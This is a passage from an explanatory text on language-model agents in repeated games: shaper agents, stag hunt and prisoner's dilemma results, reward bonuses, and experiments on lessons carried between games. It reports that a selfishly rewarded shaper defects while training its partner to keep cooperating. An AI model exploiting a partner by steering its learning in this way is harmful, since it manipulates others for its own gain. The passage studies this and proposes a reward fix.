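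When both agents learned independently, nine runs in ten ended with both foraging, and the average reward was 1.30. The researchers then replaced one agent with a "shaper", which plays five games in a row with the same partner. The partner updates its policy after each game, while the shaper updates only after all five, using its total reward from all 100 rounds. The shaper also receives a running count of past outcomes. With a shaper present, every run ended with both agents hunting, and each earned about 3.96 per round.

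The shaper's reward in the stag hunt was its own payoff, with no prosocial term. It loses 1 per round when it hunts beside a forager, but gains 3 per round once the partner has learned to hunt too. An agent that updates after every game incurs the loss before the gain, whereas the shaper's total includes both.

The same selfish objective had a very different effect in games with greed.

| Game | Shaper's reward | Two ordinary learners, each | Shaper | Shaper's partner |
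|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt | own payoff | 1.30 | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | own payoff | 1.00 | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Chicken | own payoff | 2.00 | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | own payoff, plus 3 for mutual cooperation | 1.00 | 5.88 | 2.86 |

In the dilemma, which has the payoffs of the running example, the shaper defected while training its partner to keep cooperating. The pair's total roughly doubled, from 2 to 4.06, but the partner earned a tenth of what it would have earned from mutual defection. Influence over a partner's learning solves a coordination failure because both players want the same equilibrium, but in an incentive conflict it lets one player exploit the other.

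Garcia Segura and colleagues fixed this by changing the shaper's reward. They first considered rewarding it with the sum of both payoffs, which is equivalent to a prosocial weight of 1/2, but this made it an equilibrium for the shaper to cooperate while the partner defects. Ann and Bob reached the same outcome when only Ann was prosocial. Instead, they raised the shaper's reward for mutual cooperation from 3 to 6 and left its other payoffs unchanged. All the runs then reached mutual cooperation, and both agents earned about 3 per round, not counting the bonus.

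The bonus works better than the sum because it doesn't make being exploited attractive. With the bonus, the shaper gets 6 for cooperating with a cooperator and 4 for exploiting one, which removes the greed incentive to defect. It gets 0 for cooperating with a defector and 1 for defecting too, so the fear incentive remains. The shaper therefore has a reason to punish a partner who defects, like the conditional cooperators whose prosocial weight lies between the greed and fear thresholds.

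These results come from one model with about two billion parameters, which gave single-letter answers. Each game had five runs with a shaper. The researchers didn't compare the shaper with a prosocial agent in the stag hunt. With these payoffs, any prosocial weight above 1/3 makes hunting the best choice whatever the partner does, so a prosocial agent might have taught its partner to hunt without the shaper's longer horizon.

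### From dilemmas to coordination

Researchers can also train a language model towards a moral objective. Garcia Segura and colleagues cite *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) as an example in games of this kind. Whether training on a dilemma would help in a coordination game depends on what the model learns.

A model trained on the running dilemma could learn to give weight to its partner's payoff or to pick whichever action sounds cooperative. Both lead it to cooperate every time in the dilemma, so its behaviour there wouldn't show which it had learned. Its behaviour in other games from earlier sections would show the difference.

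| Game | A model that weighs both payoffs equally | A model that always picks the "cooperative" action |
|---|---|---|
| Running stag hunt (R = 2, T = P = 1, S = −2) | hunts if its partner is at least 37.5% likely to | always hunts |
| Chicken with R = 3, T = 5, S = 2 and P = 0 | swerves unless it thinks the other is more than 87.5% likely to | always swerves, so two such models get 6 instead of the possible 7 |
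| Hi-Lo | gains nothing from its concern | has no cooperative action to pick |

The second model would look better in a stag hunt with a willing partner but do worse with one who forages. Neither model would have learned how to settle on one of several equally good outcomes.

A related experiment by Madmoun and Lahlou shows that experience of dilemmas can mislead a model. Their agents played short prisoner's dilemmas and a three-round public goods game before the ten-round game with punishment. After each stage, Claude Opus 4.1 wrote a strategic lesson, which the researchers added to the agents' next prompt. Agents that played the whole sequence earned 154 in the last game, while agents that played only that game earned 212.

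The lessons seem to have caused the damage. Agents that played the same sequence but received neutral advice instead, such as "Consider your options carefully", earned 251. In 62 per cent of the reasoning the researchers examined from the full sequence, agents carried over the expectation that others would defect, compared with under 5 per cent after neutral advice. One agent defected in the first round because mutual defection had dominated in an earlier, shorter game.

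The agents had learned a pessimistic lesson that was true of short dilemmas and applied it where it no longer held. The same pessimism would keep agents foraging in a stag hunt, but the last game was not a stag hunt, and the lessons were text in a prompt rather than changes to the model. Madmoun and Lahlou leave open whether fine-tuning, or a sequence that begins with coordination games, would teach agents to cooperate more reliably.
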